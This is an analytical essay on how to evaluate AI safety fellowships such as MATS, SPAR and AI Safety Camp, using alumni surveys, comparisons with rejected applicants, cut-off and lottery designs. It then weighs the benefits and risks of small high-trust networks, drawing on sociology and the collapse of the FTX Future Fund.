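The response rate implies about 157 alumni, 85 of whom didn't reply. The true share still in the field would be 36% if none of those 85 were, and 90% if all of them were. MATS's later figures are close to the survey's, at 75% in one case and about 80% in its call for the summer 2026 fellowship, so the missing replies may not have distorted the result much. However, "independent researcher" is a generous category. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

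MATS also asked alumni what difference the fellowship had made, and 78% of those who replied said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. The combined figure hides how many answered only "possibly", which is much weaker evidence of an effect. In addition, 24% said MATS had brought a publication forward, including 10% who said it did so by more than six months. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research first appears.

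The most disputed result is that 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS without any stipend. A critic can plausibly argue that people this keen would have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS is mostly measuring its own skill at selection. But they may have been willing to come unpaid because they knew of no other way to get a mentor in alignment. Their willingness shows how much they wanted the fellowship, but MATS would have to ask them directly what they would have done without it.

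The survey is more informative about ties. Through MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made no connection of the kinds MATS listed. The median fellow from summer 2023 had met six potential collaborators, though 46% said they would benefit from more. These are good numbers for a programme lasting a few months, but MATS didn't ask how many collaborators people had before they arrived, or what fields the people they met there had trained in. The results therefore don't distinguish a fellow who met six machine learning researchers from one whose six contacts included two lawyers.

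A few of the written answers mention policy. One respondent wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government, and another was thinking of moving into AI governance because people there seemed to lack technical knowledge. Alumni like these could connect technical and governance work, and it would be useful to know how many there are.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, mostly from recent cohorts. When asked how the fellowship had helped them, alumni most often mentioned increased research or technical skill (32 mentions). A stronger CV had 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. In its written summary, MATS nevertheless puts connections and credentials first and says alumni named skills less often. Connections and references together had 45 mentions, which could justify that order, but skill was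 still the most common single answer.

The breakdown by cohort needs even more caution. The groups range from 4 to 20 people, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. In one cohort of 18, the results list 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies, figures that are very unlikely to both describe where people work now. MATS sensibly treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

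Kairos runs SPAR, a large remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors, and supports AI safety groups at universities. To find out where its participants had gone, it had an AI agent search for them online and then checked each result by hand (Kairos, 2026). It found about 80 people in full-time roles at organisations that met its fairly high standard. This method avoids survey non-response, and Kairos reasonably calls the figure conservative.

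Kairos has weaker evidence that it deserves the credit. It says that many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme, and that surveys before and after its own programmes support its view. But a student with no other contacts might have found another programme if Kairos hadn't existed. Interest in the field is also rising quickly for reasons unrelated to these programmes. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants cited recent AI news as their reason. Some of the change between surveys taken before and after a programme would therefore come from this wider rise in interest.

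### The funder's survey of influences

The most widely quoted evidence comes from Coefficient Giving. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. According to Asya Bergal, 60% of respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding among their four most important influences. (80,000 Hours puts it at over 60%.)

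The question's one real strength was that it gave no list of options, so some people answered "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". An alumnus who names a programme unprompted has probably thought of it as important for some time.

But the survey offers little evidence about research fellowships. Respondents named university groups most often (25% of 329), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety (11%). Only six people, or 2%, named MATS. It had few alumni in 2023, and more people would surely name it now, but even then the other answers show that most people encountered the subject well before they reached a fellowship.

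Coefficient Giving also chose a sample of people who were already in the field or close to it. This left out people who went to the same university groups but lost interest, and people whom a bad event had put off. If a quarter of those who stayed name their university group, the groups may have been decisive for them, or may just be where people with this interest spend their time at university.

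The career paths Bergal describes show how hard it is to divide credit among organisations. Catherine discovered 80,000 Hours before university and then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, where someone told them to apply to what is now the ERA fellowship. They then did a GovAI fellowship, which they found even more helpful, and later applied for a job at Open Philanthropy. Four organisations can truthfully include Catherine in their results, so a donor who adds those results together will count one career four times.

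### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed the published results of 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS, PIBBSS, ERA, BlueDot, Horizon and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims, and one gave the full cost of each outcome.

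BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates landed "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such roles or explain how it calculated the figure. 80,000 Hours' totals imply a much lower rate of 14%. The two figures could be compatible if BlueDot counted only people who finished a course as graduates and included roles outside AI safety.

An audit of published material can't rule out private comparisons. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. He also suspected that the funder's staff might judge AI safety work better than an outside evaluator would. They may well know the research better, but they would still need to find out what rejected applicants went on to do, and other donors can't check unpublished studies.

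The audit quickly led ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an attempt to account for people who hadn't replied, and the cost per outcome. ML4Good also said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

AI Safety Camp, whose participants spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor, was the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp takes people at an earlier stage than MATS, so its estimate can't fairly be compared with MATS's much higher figures. Arb Research adds that the camp draws on people who are already interested, and that some who seem to have progressed a lot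 might have done so without it. However, Holton and Yagudin (2024), who wrote the assessment, disclose that both of the firm's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp.

### Where fellows go next

The largest dataset on fellows' careers covers 647 people from nine programmes. One researcher compiled it by hand, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and included current fellows as well as alumni. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, 80 of them beforehand and 72 afterwards, with some doing both. Adding up the alumni of several programmes will therefore count many people more than once.

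Some programmes come earlier than others in the sequence of fellowships people take. About 20% of ERA's fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS's. If ERA is meant to prepare people for more advanced programmes, this may be a success, but a survey that counts only jobs would record it as a failure.

The dataset also gives the ten strongest links between programmes, measured by how many people had done both. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

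| Kind of link | Pairs of programmes, with number of people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical with technical | MATS and SPAR (13), MATS and AI Safety Camp (9), MATS and the ARENA engineering bootcamp (7), Apart Research and SPAR (5) | 34 |
| Governance with governance | GovAI and ERA (13), GovAI and IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (9), GovAI and Talos (7), GovAI and Pivotal (4) | 33 |
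| Technical with governance | MATS and ERA (6), MATS and Talos (4) | 10 |

Only 10 of the 77 moves, or 13%, are between technical and governance programmes. MATS and GovAI have the most alumni in the dataset, with 218 and 118, but the table doesn't list them as a pair. The smallest overlaps it lists are four people, so at most four can have done both programmes. If fellows moved between GovAI and MATS as readily as between GovAI and ERA, allowing for the size of each programme, about 34 people would have done both.

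Seniority is probably part of the explanation, since MATS and GovAI both take fairly advanced people, who have less need of a second fellowship. The labels are also rough, because ERA has both technical and governance tracks. Some of its links with GovAI may come from technical people moving into governance, and some of its links with MATS may come from technical people who stayed in their subject. The list covers only the ten largest links, and the dozens of smaller ones it omits could include many more moves between technical and governance work.

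Relying on LinkedIn probably also makes the programmes look more successful than they are, because people who have left the field may have removed a three-month fellowship from their profile or never listed it. The dataset does include about 30 people (4.5%) who worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which some donors would consider worse than leaving the field.

The most important limitation of data on career moves is that they don't show who works together. A programmer could do MATS and then GovAI without ever working with a lawyer, and a MATS fellow could write several papers with a lawyer without ever applying to a governance programme. The moves suggest that technical and governance fellows follow separate career paths, which would give them fewer chances to meet, but measuring collaboration would require data on joint papers and projects.

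### Comparing winners with the people who nearly won

The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, which funds biomedical research, runs a programme that is a good model. According to its *Career Awards at the Scientific Interface*, each award pays $560,000 over five years to a researcher moving into biology from a subject such as physics, mathematics or computer science. The award supports the last part of a postdoc and the first three years of a faculty post, when interdisciplinary researchers seem most likely to stop publishing.

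In *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of BWF Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral to Faculty Transition*, Sekhon, Scott and colleagues compared winners of the Burroughs Wellcome Fund's award with three other groups: applicants who reached the final interview but didn't get an award, applicants rejected before that stage, and a random selection of people who held a similar, highly competitive award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Burroughs Wellcome winners received federal grants more often, and got more money from them, than the unsuccessful applicants and the NIH group.

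The finalists are the most useful comparison because they had passed every stage of selection except the last, though the interviewers presumably saw something they preferred in the winners. The NIH group helps test whether any prestigious award would have had the same effect. But federal grants are an odd measure of an interdisciplinary programme, since a physicist could win many of them after giving up biology.

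The Burroughs Wellcome Fund's *Early Career Outcomes* covers an older programme, which supported 367 trainees through grants awarded from 1996 to 2000. A majority of the alumni who replied to a survey described their work as interdisciplinary, but the survey had no comparison group. A fellowship on existential risk could ask both its fellows and its rejected finalists which disciplines' methods they now use.

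Following rejected applicants is quite feasible. The National Academies' *Outcomes for the Markey Scholars* used CVs, grant records and citations to study 113 biomedical researchers who had won support from a charitable trust and 127 candidates who hadn't, and identified where they worked ten years after their postdocs. Following applicants would be much easier for a programme that began in 2022.

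Whether a fellowship appears to help can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* compares successful and unsuccessful applicants to a Harvard research training scheme. Later, 72% of the successful applicants and 58% of the unsuccessful ones won NIH funding, but the two groups published at nearly the same rate, about 2.9 and 2.8 papers a year. The funding comparison left out anyone who had stopped doing this kind of research, so it would miss the scheme's main benefit if that was to keep people in research.

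### Just above and just below the line

A better method compares applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Suppose a programme has 120 places and Ruth, the machine learning postdoc, comes 121st. The person in 120th place is probably no better than she is, and a different reviewer might have swapped them. If applicants just above the cut-off are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship is probably the reason.

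Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. In its simplest form it fits the equation

Y = a + τD + b(s − c) + e

where Y is the outcome, s is an applicant's score, c is the cut-off, and D is 1 for people above it and 0 for people below. The term b(s − c) allows for the fact that people with better scores tend to do better anyway, and e is everything else. The number of interest is τ, the sudden jump at the cut-off.

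In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 young scientists who narrowly won large NIH grants with 623 who narrowly lost. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in their publications, citations and several other respects. They estimated that a near miss carried a 12.6% chance that a scientist would leave the NIH system for good within ten years. Among those who stayed, however, the losers did better. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% for the winners.

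Wang and colleagues concluded that early failure makes persistent people stronger. A later replication on 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America suggests another explanation. Unsuccessful applicants may apply again only if their work is going unusually well, while successful ones apply again regardless. The unsuccessful applicants who remain would then be an unusually strong group, even if failure did not help them.

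An evaluation of a fellowship could easily mislead if it compared only the people who stayed in the field. Suppose only the strongest of MATS's rejected applicants stay in AI safety. Their papers might be better on average than the fellows' papers, and a careless evaluator would conclude that MATS makes researchers worse. The evaluator has to count everyone who applied, including those who left the field.

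The replication also shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won a more senior grant, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the apparent benefit of winning was therefore due to better applicants winning more often. The remaining difference seemed to come mainly from winners applying again more often, since reviewers didn't give them higher scores. A fellowship could respond by writing to its best rejected applicants and urging them to apply again.

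Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected is difficult in practice mainly because there are so few of them. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second ended up in the field, an evaluator making even a simple comparison of percentages would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a MATS cohort is far smaller than that, so several programmes would have to pool their data. They would learn whether fellowships work in general, but less about any one programme.

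Not every fellowship has a score cutoff that separates applicants who get offers from those who don't. At MATS, the score only determines who reaches the last stage, and applicants just above or below that cutoff have little chance of an offer. An evaluator would have to use the mentors' rankings instead, one stream at a time.

Rejected applicants also go to other programs. If an applicant rejected by MATS joins ERA instead, comparing them with a MATS fellow shows how much better MATS is than ERA. This is roughly what a donor needs to know when deciding whether to fund more places at MATS, but it doesn't show whether the field should have fellowships at all.

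Both donors might object that the people near the cutoff aren't the ones who matter. A member of ML4Good's staff thinks that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that those ranked lowest rarely do surprisingly well. The auditor replied that outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its largest difference near the cutoff. Neither the staff member nor the auditor has data on this. The answer may also vary by discipline, since a brilliant machine learning student will hear about AI safety from several sources but an equally brilliant law professor may not. A programme could therefore learn a lot by analysing its outsiders separately.

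### Drawing lots

A lottery would give stronger evidence of a fellowship's effects. A programme with 120 places could give the first 90 to its highest-ranked applicants and draw the other 30 at random from the next 60. Each person in the draw would have an even chance, so any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the fellowship or to luck. One cohort would be too small to show much, but four would put 120 people in each group. MATS runs three cohorts a year, so it could reach that number in about 16 months, but would then have to wait for outcomes.

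Supporters of lotteries argue that rankings of applicants near the cutoff are mostly noise. In one exercise, a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest had initially seemed below average.

Losing a place by lottery at a critical moment in one's career would still feel unfair. A programme could reduce the damage by explaining the rules in advance and giving those who lose a certificate showing that they qualified for the draw. The certificate would have some value because employers treat selection as a signal.

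Selecting fellows at random is harder when mentors choose them, as they do at MATS. The mentors there aren't paid, and Kidd says the best of them want to work only with the best applicants. He thinks good mentors are much rarer than good fellows. A mentor who would be equally happy with either of two candidates might agree to toss a coin, but nobody could make her do it.

A programme can also admit everyone it wants and randomise what happens next. *Grant writing coaching groups* describes a trial of this kind, in which early-career scientists received different versions of a coaching programme. Some had longer coaching, and some had a scientific mentor involved in a structured way. Among faculty members who submitted a proposal, the structured involvement of a mentor roughly doubled the odds of success, while longer coaching had no such effect. (The results leave out people who never submitted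 one, so they carry some of the same risk as Wang and colleagues' comparison of survivors.)

An experiment would suit the question of who works together particularly well. A fellowship could assign half its technical fellows a second adviser from law or policy and leave the others with the usual arrangement, without denying any applicant a place. The Harvard experimenters did something similar when they sent scientists to different rooms, but fellows would have months rather than 90 minutes to find a shared problem.

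### Counting ties before and after

To measure new ties, a programme has to know which ties already existed. The application form is the best place to ask, because everyone fills it in, including those who are rejected. The programme could ask applicants to name the people they have discussed research with in the past six months, and each person's field. It could then ask again at the end of the programme and a year later.

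Suppose fellows average one research contact outside their own discipline at the start and five a year later, while applicants who narrowly missed selection go from one to three. The fellowship's effect is then about two contacts. MATS surveyed only fellows, and only afterwards, so its survey would have recorded five. Kairos's surveys before and after its programmes might find a rise of four, but without data on those applicants they couldn't show that half of that rise would have happened anyway.

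Besides asking fellows about their contacts, the follow-up should ask whether they have used anything a contact knew, such as a method, a dataset or a point of law, and whether it changed their project. Fellows will exaggerate a little, so an evaluator could check their answers against joint papers, which are public and also available for rejected applicants.

### Why programmes don't wait

Some people who run fellowships think the drawbacks of all this would outweigh the benefits. Kidd describes MATS as working in a "wartime mentality". He expects AI that matches human abilities within a few years, and the results he cares about most, such as new organisations and important research, take 6 to 18 months to appear after a fellowship ends. An experiment that made a cohort slightly worse could waste the time of mentors the field can't replace.

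He also objects that the critics measure the wrong thing. MATS's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. That is a fair aim, but it makes the comparison easier, because an evaluator could measure how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field.

Another objection is that counting placements misses much of fellowships' value. Fellowships save employers time by screening candidates, and they introduce people who later start organisations together. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. A single organisation like that could justify several cohorts, but an average over applicants near the cut-off would probably not include it.

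Nobody can measure how much a fellowship reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is its final purpose, and researchers disagree about whether some well-known safety techniques have helped or done harm by making AI more useful. A study of careers can't settle either question, but it could at least show funders whether their money changes what people do.

The argument from urgency is much weaker against studying past applicants than against lotteries, because studying past applicants takes nothing away from mentors or fellows. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and most of the outcomes are on public profiles. Programmes would need to deal with consent, since people applied to get a place and not to take part in research, but new application forms could ask for permission with a checkbox.

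Kairos is already building part of what such a study needs, a database called Talent Commons. It will let programmes share information about participants and applicants who consent, and Kairos hopes to use it to track what programmes achieve as well. Coefficient Giving has just given Kairos $50 million, which is meant to last two years, so an 18-month follow-up of this winter's successful and rejected applicants would be ready before the money runs out.

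## What small, high-trust networks gain and lose

Trust here means relying on someone's judgement or discretion without checking it. Ryan Kidd's reply to the auditor of MATS relied partly on unpublished investigations by Coefficient Giving, so a donor who accepts the reply is trusting the judgement of Coefficient's staff about what works. A biologist who shows a colleague an unpublished paper on a dangerous microbe relies on the colleague's discretion.

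The field has long worked like this. McGeorge Bundy approached universities he already rated highly, and regrantors choose recipients on a donor's behalf. They save the cost of checking, which is worth paying only if

qL > c

where c is the cost of a check, L is the loss from a bad decision and q is the chance that the check prevents one. Suppose that investigating an applicant takes $3,000 of a funder's staff time, and that the worst outcome is a grant that achieves nothing. For a $50,000 grant, the investigation pays only if it has more than a 6% chance of preventing that outcome. For a $1 million grant, 0.3% is enough. Trust therefore makes most sense for small grants, except where a small grant could do great harm, as in some areas of biology.

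### The case for a small circle

Strangers take time to assess. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently picked people for a new AI safety team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. He has to vet anyone else, because they are "literally a random person from the internet". The field has few senior people, and vetting takes time they could spend on research.

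Altair's shortcut repeats whatever bias let his acquaintances into the field. If he overlooks an ideal microbiologist who knows nobody in AI safety, he will never find out. He saves time, but the field as a whole bears the loss. It helps when a few organisations assess strangers on everyone's behalf, as MATS and other fellowships do. But references from AI safety organisations were the best predictor of getting into MATS, so newcomers need someone to vouch for them even there.

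A second argument concerns secrets. Some biological findings could help somebody build a weapon, and a secret is harder to keep in a large group. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 18% for 20 people and 87% for 200. This is a reason to keep a group small, but not to fill it with similar people, because ten biologists and ten lawyers are no more likely to leak than twenty biologists.

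Critics worry that people will use secrecy to avoid criticism. The issue came up in the comments on a forum post where Cremer and Kemp described how colleagues had received *Democratising Risk*. One commenter thought funders had a duty to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others replied that people should argue against bad ideas rather than suppress them. Another asked whether this applied to methods for making bioweapons, and someone replied that these are more like instructions than arguments.

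That distinction settles most cases. A protocol for making a pathogen more infectious should stay within a small circle, while criticism of a funder's priorities belongs in public. Mirror bacteria are a harder case, because arguing that they would be dangerous also means telling people that they might be possible. Somebody has to decide such cases, preferably with advice from people who aren't the author's friends.

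Time may also be short. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that to someone who expects human-level AI within two years, there is no time to stand around writing.

But the belief that time is short is one of the network's own opinions, and the argument gives members a reason not to wait for outsiders who might dispute it. Defenders can answer that they don't need to be certain. If there is a one in three chance that such AI arrives within two years, research that appears in the third year has a one in three chance of being too late. This justifies hurrying when mistakes are easy to reverse. A researcher can correct a blog post the next day, but changing a law or the direction of a field takes much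 longer.

Members of a small network have more to lose by behaving badly. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash criticised three people who had left an organisation concerned with existential risk for work that casebash thought would speed up AI. Casebash argued that the departures damaged trust and gave funders a reason to doubt the former employer, and suggested more careful hiring.

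An employer who follows that advice will tend to hire people who already share its views. Members of a close network can also punish disagreement as easily as dishonesty, since both look like disloyalty to them. But some promises are hard to enforce without this social pressure. The Future of Life Institute asks fellows who join certain AI companies to give away half their pay. Few employers could write such a term into a contract, so they have to rely on people caring what their colleagues think.

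### Closed networks and brokers

Sociologists have a theory of when that reliance works. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), James Coleman described New York diamond merchants who let each other take bags of stones away to inspect in private. The stones could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and no formal safeguard stopped a merchant from swapping one for a fake. They could take this risk because they lived in the same part of Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and married into each other's families. A thief would have lost his family, religious and community ties as well as his business.

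Coleman's explanation was that the network was closed, meaning that most of a person's contacts also knew one another. Closed networks make trust safer because news of bad behaviour spreads. Suppose Anna cheats both Ben and Carla. If they know each other, they can compare notes, warn others and punish her together, whereas if they had never met, each could only stop dealing with her.

Other news travels less well, because people whose contacts all know each other tend to hear the same things. Ronald Burt studied brokers, people who link groups that otherwise have few ties. For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he asked 673 managers at a large American electronics company how to improve its supply chain, and had senior executives rate their answers. Managers whose contacts came from separate groups had better ideas, by the executives' ratings, as well as higher pay and better evaluations.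 They may not have been more original than their colleagues. An idea that is ordinary in one department can be valuable in another, and a broker is well placed to carry it across. (Able managers may also attract more varied contacts, so the contacts don't necessarily explain all of the difference.)

Brian Uzzi, who later co-wrote the study of scientific prizes, looked for the best balance between the two kinds of network in Broadway musicals. He and Jarrett Spiro traced 2,092 people who made 474 musicals between 1945 and 1989 for *Collaboration and Creativity* (2005). They measured the whole industry's network with

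Q = (C ÷ C<sub>r</sub>) ÷ (L ÷ L<sub>r</sub>)

where C is how often two of a person's collaborators had also worked with each other, L is the average number of steps between two people, and C<sub>r</sub> and L<sub>r</sub> are the same figures for a random network of similar size. A high Q means tight clusters with short routes between them.

Musicals' earnings and reviews improved as Q rose, up to a point, and then worsened. Uzzi and Spiro suggest that when Q was low, good material stayed with the people who had invented it. With more links, it spread, and people took more risks because they had colleagues in common. When Q was very high, everyone was drawing on the same conventions. The finding fits both Coleman and Burt, but Q describes a whole industry in a given year, so the finding rests on only 45 years of one industry. Audiences can also reject a musical on opening night, while researchers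 on existential risk may wait decades to find out that they all shared a mistake.

### When a broker leaves

Suppose ten technical researchers, including Ruth, the machine learning postdoc, all know each other, and so do ten policy researchers. Each group has 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 ties, or 90 in all. Of the 100 possible ties between the groups, only three exist. The table shows how many cross-group pairs know each other or share a contact who could introduce them, before and after Ruth takes a job elsewhere and loses touch.

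| Who holds the three cross-ties on the technical side | Before Ruth leaves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth holds all three | 37 of 100 pairs | 0 of 90 |
| Ruth holds two, a colleague holds one | 44 of 100 | 18 of 90 |
| Ruth and two colleagues hold one each, with different policy researchers | 51 of 100 | 34 of 90 |

In the first case, Ruth has only 12 of the network's 93 ties, but when she leaves, the two groups lose all contact. Her nine colleagues may not notice for some time, because they can still talk to one another. They also lose what she had learned, for example that lawyers and engineers mean different things by "risk".

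The groups could protect themselves without spending more time on relationships. If everyone dropped one tie inside their own group and made one in the other, there would still be 93 ties, with 80 inside the groups and 13 between them. If the pairs were chosen well, every technical researcher would be at most one introduction away from every policy researcher. Each person would still know eight of their nine closest colleagues, so cheating would still be hard to hide.

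Those ties are hard to make. If a policy researcher misleads Ruth, his reputation hardly suffers, because her colleagues don't know him and his don't know her. Cross-ties lack the protection that Coleman's merchants had, which may be why so few people form them without a programme that vouches for both sides.

Nobody seems to have mapped the ties between technical and policy researchers on existential risk. The nearest study covers AI safety and AI ethics, the latter a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased algorithms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields in the co-authorship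 network.

The divide between safety and ethics accounts for only about five percentage points of the second figure, which was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Prolific authors lie on many routes in any such network, so the figure is weak evidence of heavy dependence on a few brokers. Roytburg and Miller also call the links fragile, because the 1%'s share fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But 1% of the 4,564 authors in this part of the analysis is about 46 people, so removing 100 probably removed them all. The share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

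Their most convincing evidence of a divide is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, moderately fewer than the 21.5% under random labels. Half of the authors had used terms from both fields, so the 83.1% figure must depend on how the analysis treats them.

### A test with real money

The FTX Future Fund is the best test of trust in this field because it moved a lot of money quickly and then failed completely. Its money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund launched in late February 2022, and by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022), or about $8 million a week. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute took about six months to allocate $7 million.

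FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* explains how the fund's delegated grantmaking was meant to work. The fund first invited 21 regrantors, then expanded to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It looked for people with varied contacts who didn't already have easy access to money. Regrantors found projects, dealt with the applicants and recommended grants to staff, who screened them for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours.

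Regrantors' unspent budgets expired after about six months, and the fund paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grants. Both rules encouraged spending, though more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The fund also paid them for the quality of their grants and offered extra pay if it later backed a project that a regrantor had started.

Early on, regrantors made 168 grants worth about $31 million, most of which the fund thought it wouldn't otherwise have known about. But about 80% of the money went to projects that staff would probably have funded without deferring to the regrantor. The programme therefore relied on trusted people mainly to find projects, and only about $6 million depended on their judgement alone.

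A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered him money to work on biosecurity full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that wouldn't wait. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he took it to work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A panel that met quarterly would probably have decided too late. Leach was a stranger to the fund, so his case shows that a small network can reach outsiders if its members look for them.

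The fund's open call did worse at this. It attracted more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69. The fund had hoped for founders from outside its circle, but most of the applications that interested it came from people who already worked on its topics or belonged to the effective altruism community. Three weeks is little time for an outsider to hear about a new fund and come up with a project, so a longer call might have done better.

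A second group of more than 50 people could recommend grants but had no budgets, and the fund assigned people to the two groups partly at random. Comparing the groups could have shown what giving people their own budgets adds to a good network. The fund planned a systematic review for the autumn, but no results seem to have appeared before FTX collapsed in November.

The fund's staff then resigned. In an open letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Some university researchers never received money they had been counting on. Others tried to return theirs before anyone could order them to, according to a summary of Reuters reporting by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Bankruptcy law can let an insolvent company's administrators reclaim gifts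 it made, so even grantees who had been paid couldn't safely spend the money. Some also faced a moral question, because the money may have belonged to FTX's customers (The Deep Dive, *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

The failure lay in trusting the donor, not in regranting. The money would have disappeared on the same day even if strangers had spent months reviewing every application. The fund's staff relied on FTX, the regrantors relied on the staff, and the grantees relied on all of them. If none of them had checked whether the money was sound, the agreement of a hundred respected people added very little evidence that it was, though it looked convincing.

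Outsiders missed the fraud too. Venture capital firms, which employ people to examine companies, had put more than a billion dollars into FTX. But those firms generally had other investments, while some grantees had planned a year of their lives around one promised grant. Even a network that couldn't have detected the fraud could have limited the damage by not depending on a single donor.

### Evidence of insularity

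Bankman-Fried's rise also prompted the main academic study of the AI safety community. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed had noticed a small, tight-knit group at AI events, and she wanted to know how his money would affect its influence. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had accepted the Future Fund's money to buy themselves out of teaching, and that they thought of it as just another grant and hadn't looked into the ideas behind it.

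In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one epistemic community, as the arms control experts studied by Emanuel Adler had. An abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four parts of the community's culture that they studied: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Each of these both recruits people and produces knowledge, so the two activities reinforce each other.

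The contests run by the Alignment Research Center and the Future Fund fit the idea that a prize competition can build a community as well as produce answers. The sponsor chose the question, stated it in its own terms and judged the answers itself, so a newcomer who wanted to win had to learn to think somewhat like the judges.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest is a partial counterexample, since most of its winners disagreed with the sponsor. The separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the institute's tournament, but by the time of the award it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, according to Schukraft. A funder might support a critic in this way either to tame criticism or to encourage more of it.

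*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also describe the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone will come to think alike. Their evidence is descriptive, so it can show how members share ideas but not whether they agree more than climate scientists or economists do. Ahmed's claim that the community lacks a culture of disclosure is anecdotal. She told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention a project's links to effective altruism, but she did not say how many. Some organisations do disclose such links. Arb Research, for instance, reported that both its directors had attended the camp it was assessing.

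The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose editors had looked for papers that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had found some of these papers too negative about the computing community. The editors arranged a "supportive" peer review, in which the contributors reviewed one another's work. The study criticizes an insular community, but it was itself published through a small group of sympathetic colleagues. This doesn't make it wrong, and if anything it supports one of the better arguments for small networks, that they can protect work mainstream reviewers dislike.

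AI safety researchers once needed that protection too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Its researchers built their own institutions, which Transformer describes as closely connected. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends or partners at the AI companies whose models they are supposed to judge.

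These are much the same ties that made it safe for merchants to hand over a bag of diamonds, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled the conflicts in good faith. But it may be years before anyone notices that friends have been too generous about each other's research, whereas a merchant soon discovers a fake stone.

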